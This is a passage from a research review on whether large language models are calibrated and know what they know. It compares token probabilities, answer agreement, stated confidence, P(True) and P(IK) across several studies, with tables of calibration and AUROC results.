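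Ma and colleagues corrected the probabilities with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from confidence to accuracy that never falls. On GSMHard, this reduced the ECE of the Llama model's answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064. But when they applied the curve fitted on GSMHard to GSM8K, the same model's ECE rose by 0.189. The right conversion from token probability to accuracy depends on the questions, so a correction fitted on one set of questions can fail on another.

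Müller and colleagues also found token probabilities unreliable, but for a different reason. In an experiment separate from their tests of letter probabilities, they collected 685,000 long responses from 12 post-trained models and compared four measures of confidence. One of these, claim-conditioned probability, takes the likely alternatives to each token and estimates how much of their probability belongs to alternatives that agree with the meaning of the text. It then multiplies these estimates over the whole response, without correcting for length.

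Responses to the GPQA science questions averaged 2,403 tokens. Over that many tokens, the product of the estimates is 0.09 if every estimate is 0.999, and about three in a hundred billion if every estimate is 0.99. The product was therefore close to zero whether or not the answer was right. Ma and colleagues' averages, by contrast, were mostly too high. The two results are consistent because one comes from multiplying the estimates over the whole response and the other from averaging them.

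### Agreement in post-trained models

Müller and colleagues also measured the agreement between a model's final answers, which is a form of meaning-level confidence. They used 250 questions from each of eight datasets and sampled ten responses to every prompt. Accuracy rose with agreement, and they report that agreement was well calibrated across models and datasets. The models' stated confidence was not well calibrated, since most models used only a few high values, and in the instruction-tuned models these were unrelated to accuracy. Asking a model whether its own answer was true also failed in this experiment.

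Only 90,000 of the 685,000 responses, those for the three arithmetic datasets, required the model to produce its own answer. For the five multiple-choice datasets, Müller and colleagues showed the model one option at a time and asked it to reason about whether that option was correct. These responses were long, but each had only two possible conclusions.

One of the study's summary measures, the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, can be high even when a model is badly calibrated. If accuracy rose linearly from 50% to 70% as confidence rose from 0 to 100%, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be badly calibrated. The claim of good calibration therefore depends on the calibration plots and the ECE.

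Wang and colleagues got much worse results with five commercial models. They sampled fifty replies to each question in SimpleQA, PopQA (questions about little-known people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). They also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The table below shows the results for two of the three datasets, with agreement measured on held-out replies.

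| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.18 | 0.52 | 10.1% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 20.5% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 15.1% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.35 | 0.61 | 6.9% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
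| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 5.3% | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but even the best ECE, 0.17, is far from good calibration. Using the same replies to choose an answer and measure its agreement biases agreement upward, but this can't explain the poor calibration, because using held-out replies lowered the ECE by only 0.006 to 0.020. The comparison also slightly favours agreement, because Wang and colleagues recorded a stated confidence of 100% whenever they could not find one in the reply.

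The main cause is that the models often repeated the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 48% of the time, but on average about 84% of its replies to a question agreed. This is one of the three cases in which stated confidence was closer to accuracy than agreement was. Sampling more replies would not help, because it would only estimate the same overly high agreement more precisely.

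Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA, with the same number of samples and nearly the same measure as Wang and colleagues used. Hard factual questions without options therefore don't necessarily make models overconfident. Post-training most likely explains the difference, especially since Nakkiran and colleagues' post-trained models were often overconfident too. The comparison is not exact, because the two studies used different models and prompts, and Wang and colleagues tested no base models.

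Wang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Müller and colleagues, since both studies tested post-trained models. The type of question probably accounts for much of the difference. A model can go wrong at many points in a long calculation, so its wrong answers tend to differ, and agreement among its answers is a useful sign that they are right. When a model recalls a fact, it may have learned one wrong answer and give it nearly every time. Müller and colleagues note that their measure would fail if a model repeated errors in this way, but they did not find this to be a systematic problem on their datasets.

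The studies also differ on reasoning. Müller and colleagues describe the earlier work on meaning-level confidence as limited to short answers, and present their results as evidence that calibration persists in long reasoning. In fact, Nakkiran and colleagues had tested reasoning on mathematics and found poor calibration in both base and post-trained models. Several differences in design could explain this:

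- Müller and colleagues left out base models, which they thought did not understand the task well enough to write long answers. Some of their models had special training in reasoning, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues prompted ordinary base and instruction-tuned models to reason.
- They tested 250 questions per dataset with ten responses each, compared with up to 10,000 questions with fifty responses each. Small errors in calibration are harder to detect in the smaller sample.
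- Most of their responses judged a single option, which leaves no room for the many different wrong answers that make a correct majority look weak.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. For long reasoning, the safest reading is that greater agreement usually means an answer is more likely to be right, but 60% agreement may not mean a 60% chance of being right.

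Calibration therefore carries over to open answers most clearly for base models that answer directly, provided that researchers count answers with the same meaning together. Even for these models, the probability of a single string is a poor substitute because it also depends on wording and length. Nakkiran and colleagues' results also show that a base model can be calibrated without a list containing the right answer, although such a list makes it easier to answer correctly. For post-trained models, researchers can't assume that letter probabilities or agreement between open answers are calibrated without testing them on similar questions.

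## Whether calibrated letters show that a model knows what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues call calibration a way to "bootstrap towards self-knowledge". They argue that a model must know something about what it knows if it gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?". Lettered exam questions are about subjects such as planets or law, not about the model, so inferring self-knowledge from calibrated letters needs an argument.

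### Frequencies, uncertainty about the world, and self-knowledge

Calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, regardless of how the model arrived at them. Whether the predictions reflect uncertainty about the world and whether they reflect self-knowledge are separate questions about where they come from.

Uncertainty about the world is uncertainty about the subject of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a test named LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the correct probability from United States life tables. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, because nobody can know when a particular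 person will die. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses had a 53.8% chance of success, its average stated confidence was 53.4%, and its ECE was 0.025. A model can do this well by knowing the life tables, without any information about itself.

Self-knowledge, by contrast, concerns the model's own chance of answering correctly. The capital of Burkina Faso is a settled fact, but some models will name it correctly and others won't. A model has self-knowledge in this sense if something inside it varies with that chance, and not only with how hard the question is for everyone.

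When a model answers a lettered question, the probability it gives its chosen option is also its probability that its answer is right. Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest year, gives 75% to Mercury, and therefore chooses B, the letter for Mercury. The model only needs to estimate which planet has the shortest year, but a researcher can read the 75% as a measure of the model's reliability.

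### The argument in three premises

The inference from calibrated letters to self-knowledge can be set out as follows.

1. A model's letter probabilities match how often the letters are correct.
2. They could match only if the model represented its own chance of being right.
3. A model that represents its own chance of being right knows what it knows.

There is good evidence that option-letter probabilities match accuracy for large base models that see a list of options in a familiar format. But this match doesn't require a model to represent its own chance of being right, because a guesser that gives every option 25% is also calibrated and represents nothing about the questions. Requiring discrimination as well as calibration would exclude this guesser, but a model could meet both requirements just by recognising the subject of each question. Suppose a model is right on 90% of geography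 questions and 50% of law questions, with equally many of each, and reports those percentages as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74, but it can't tell which of its law answers are wrong.

A model could also be calibrated through imitation. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence in words, point out that a model could copy a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They also give a reason to doubt that copying would produce good calibration. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz and much worse on problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so human levels of confidence would have been too low for it on the quiz and too high on the arithmetic. Imitation is less of a concern for letter probabilities than for stated confidence, because next-token training compares a letter's probability with the answer that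 followed in the text, not with how sure the writer was.

The last premise depends on what the model's representation tracks. If most models fail on questions about obscure people, a model can be well calibrated by tracking obscurity, which is a fact about the question. Only a comparison between models can distinguish this from self-knowledge. A list of options also lets a model succeed by comparing the options. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models did much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, so they went on to ask the models about single answers.

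### Judging one answer at a time

The new prompt turned an option from an existing test into a question of its own.

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
Proposed Answer: Mercury
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The researchers showed the model each question with one proposed answer at a time, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The model could therefore no longer succeed by finding the best of several listed options. On BIG-Bench, their base model with 52 billion parameters was very well calibrated, except near both ends of the scale, where it was overconfident. But True/False is still a two-letter format, with one token per answer and a guarantee that one of the two is correct, so it keeps most of the conditions that make letters easy to calibrate.

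The even split between true and false answers also makes it easier to look calibrated, because a model that always says 50% is then calibrated. If such a model judged all four options of an ordinary question separately, its probabilities would total 200%, although only one option can be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which the average total over four options was above 100% with every method of measuring confidence, including the probability of "True". If the judgements were calibrated, the average total would be exactly 100%. Renormalised letter probabilities always total 100% because they are divided by their sum, so a model can look consistent over a list of options and still assign too much probability to each one when judging it alone.

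Kadavath and colleagues then had models judge their own answers. They sampled an answer to an open question at a temperature of 1, put it in the True/False prompt, and called the probability of "True" P(True). The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school word problems, short Python programs, and LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing word in a passage. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed near 50%. Adding solved examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. With a few examples, answers with a P(True) above 50% were substantially more accurate than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

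Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less on the tasks that needed long answers. The extra answers contain information that the question alone does not. If four of the five name Thomas Jefferson, the model can count them to get a rough version of meaning-level confidence, and so could any other model that saw the same five answers.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of weaker models. For models of every size, answers from small models were the easiest to classify as right or wrong. This makes sense, since a model's own mistakes are answers it rated likely enough to produce. Chat models may also favour an answer because it appears to be theirs. On an open version of MMLU, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that Qwen3 30B's stated confidence was 26 points higher when an answer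 was in its own turn of the conversation than when it came from the user. The same change raised its P(True) by less than one point.

Kadavath and colleagues say that P(True) is about the world, because whether a proposed answer is correct doesn't depend on who proposed it. Even a perfect P(True) would only show that the model can check answers.

### Predicting success before answering

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before it proposed one. The prediction came from an extra output added to the network and trained together with the rest of the model. (Having the model state a percentage in words showed no major gain in early experiments.) To create the training data, the model answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the data 20 times with the label "I know" and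 10 times with "I don't know". The loss was cross-entropy, so the output that minimized it for that question was 20/30, or about 67%.

This kind of training directly targets calibration, and the largest predictors were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. Their performance on other tasks is better evidence of what they had learned. The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model.

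| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (not in either training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

A predictor trained only on trivia could predict which arithmetic problems the model would solve, so some of what it learned was not specific to trivia. But on LAMBADA it gave low scores to almost every item, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. If training on trivia had only connected an output to a general signal of whether the model knows the answer, the predictor should have transferred more evenly across tasks. The results are consistent with it using both a signal shared by several tasks and cues that work only for trivia.

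P(IK) also depended on text other than the question. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the predictor's training had included no questions with articles. So the predictor can't have been scoring the question alone. It may still have been estimating how hard the whole text is, since the article would make the question easier for any reader.

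A high success rate isn't always a sign of knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks a number at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

### Hard for everyone, or hard for this model

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only question difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training text. A trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each learned to predict its own success on TriviaQA. A alone answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and B alone answered 826. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) measured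 only difficulty, both models would have had higher averages on the same group of questions. The scores therefore reflect something specific to each model, though the gap between each model's two averages was only about six points.

This could come from the training labels, since A learned from A's successes and B from B's. Another model trained on the same records might do just as well, so in a second experiment the researchers trained both models on each model's record. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on newer models with MMLU questions, again without showing the answers. In the table, X and Y are the first and second model of each pair. The last column is the average of the two results where a model predicts itself, minus the average of the two where it predicts the other model. This cancels out differences in how well the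 models predict and how predictable they are.

| Pair (X, Y) | X predicts X | Y predicts X | X predicts Y | Y predicts Y | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.013 |
| Llama3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.763 | 0.013 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.737 | 0.730 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.756 | 0.005 |

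Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does. They emphasise accuracy in predicting Llama3-70B's success, which was 77.6% for Llama itself and 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. This is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same. The AUROCs are more informative. They show a positive self-advantage in all four pairs, but it is about as large as the sampling error of a single AUROC on the roughly 3,500 questions in each test. The AUROCs on MMLU are also close to the 0.74 that the model in the geography and law example reached from the subject alone.

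When the predictors could see the answers, knowing the subject mattered far more than having written the answers. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B itself. Qwen3-8B also predicted its own correctness better after training on the results of eight models (0.867) than after training on its own results alone (0.835). Much of what makes success predictable must therefore be common to many models.

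*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this overlap can hide real self-knowledge. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activations of either that model or another one as it read the question. On complete test sets, probes that used the model's own activations were not consistently better. But any two of the models tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one would succeed usually worked for the other. When the researchers scored the probes only on questions where the two models' outcomes differed, a model's own activations were better predictors on factual questions but had no advantage on mathematical ones. On TriviaQA, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.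 It was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which the researchers interpret as a trace of each model's own memory retrieval.

The signal is weak in absolute terms. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gap as a share of the distance to a perfect score, which lets us calculate the AUROCs. On TriviaQA, averaged over layers, they were about 0.48 to 0.57 for a model's own activations and 0.46 to 0.56 for the best alternative, where chance is 0.5. On these questions, signs that the other model will succeed predict the wrong outcome for the model being tested, so part of the gap may arise because these signs lower the outside probe's score. Even at the best layer, the models' own activations reach only about 0.53 to 0.61.

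Results are also mixed on whether models can predict other aspects of their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict the other's reactions to altered prompts as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that a model's own explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Even a clear self-advantage might come from similarity, since a model resembles itself most. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) finds that models predict similar models better, with no further benefit when a model predicts itself.

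### Stated confidence and letter probability

If a model had access to the uncertainty in its letter probabilities, it should be able to report it. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared letter probabilities with stated confidence for five small instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro. After the models answered, they used a follow-up prompt to ask for a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, letters | ECE, stated confidence |
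|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above letter probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Llama's average confidence was no more than about 31% when measured by letter probability, but its stated confidence was about 85%. Stated confidence was still higher than letter probability when the researchers asked for a percentage instead. On their four easier tests, the gap was usually near zero or reversed.

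Michael and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty in 11 larger models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than accuracy did, so the models were overconfident on logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. On LifeEval's hardest setting, which requires guessing the age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

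Option-letter probabilities can thus reflect uncertainty that the model does not state. The information may be out of reach by the time the model produces a number, or the model may have it and state something else. The second explanation is favoured by how much the answer depends on the way the question is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), when the model should have expressed uncertainty, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, likewise describes the problem as a readout failure. The spread of the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than its stated confidence did.

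Stated confidence reflects more than token probability. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how a model produces it by altering and blocking activations. The model gathers information from its answer, stores it at the position just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a confidence. This information explains a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. If this holds for lettered questions, a model's letter probabilities and its stated confidence depend on partly different information, so good calibration in one is little evidence of good calibration in the other.

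Models can also have usable information about their errors that they do not act on by default. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on questions from PopQA. With no special instructions, the model answered about 97% of them and got 53% of those answers wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. *I-CALM* then made it guess on the questions it had declined, and found that it had declined 88% of the questions it got wrong, but also 53% of those it got right. Its refusals were therefore related to its errors, though a model could produce the same pattern by declining whenever a name looked obscure.
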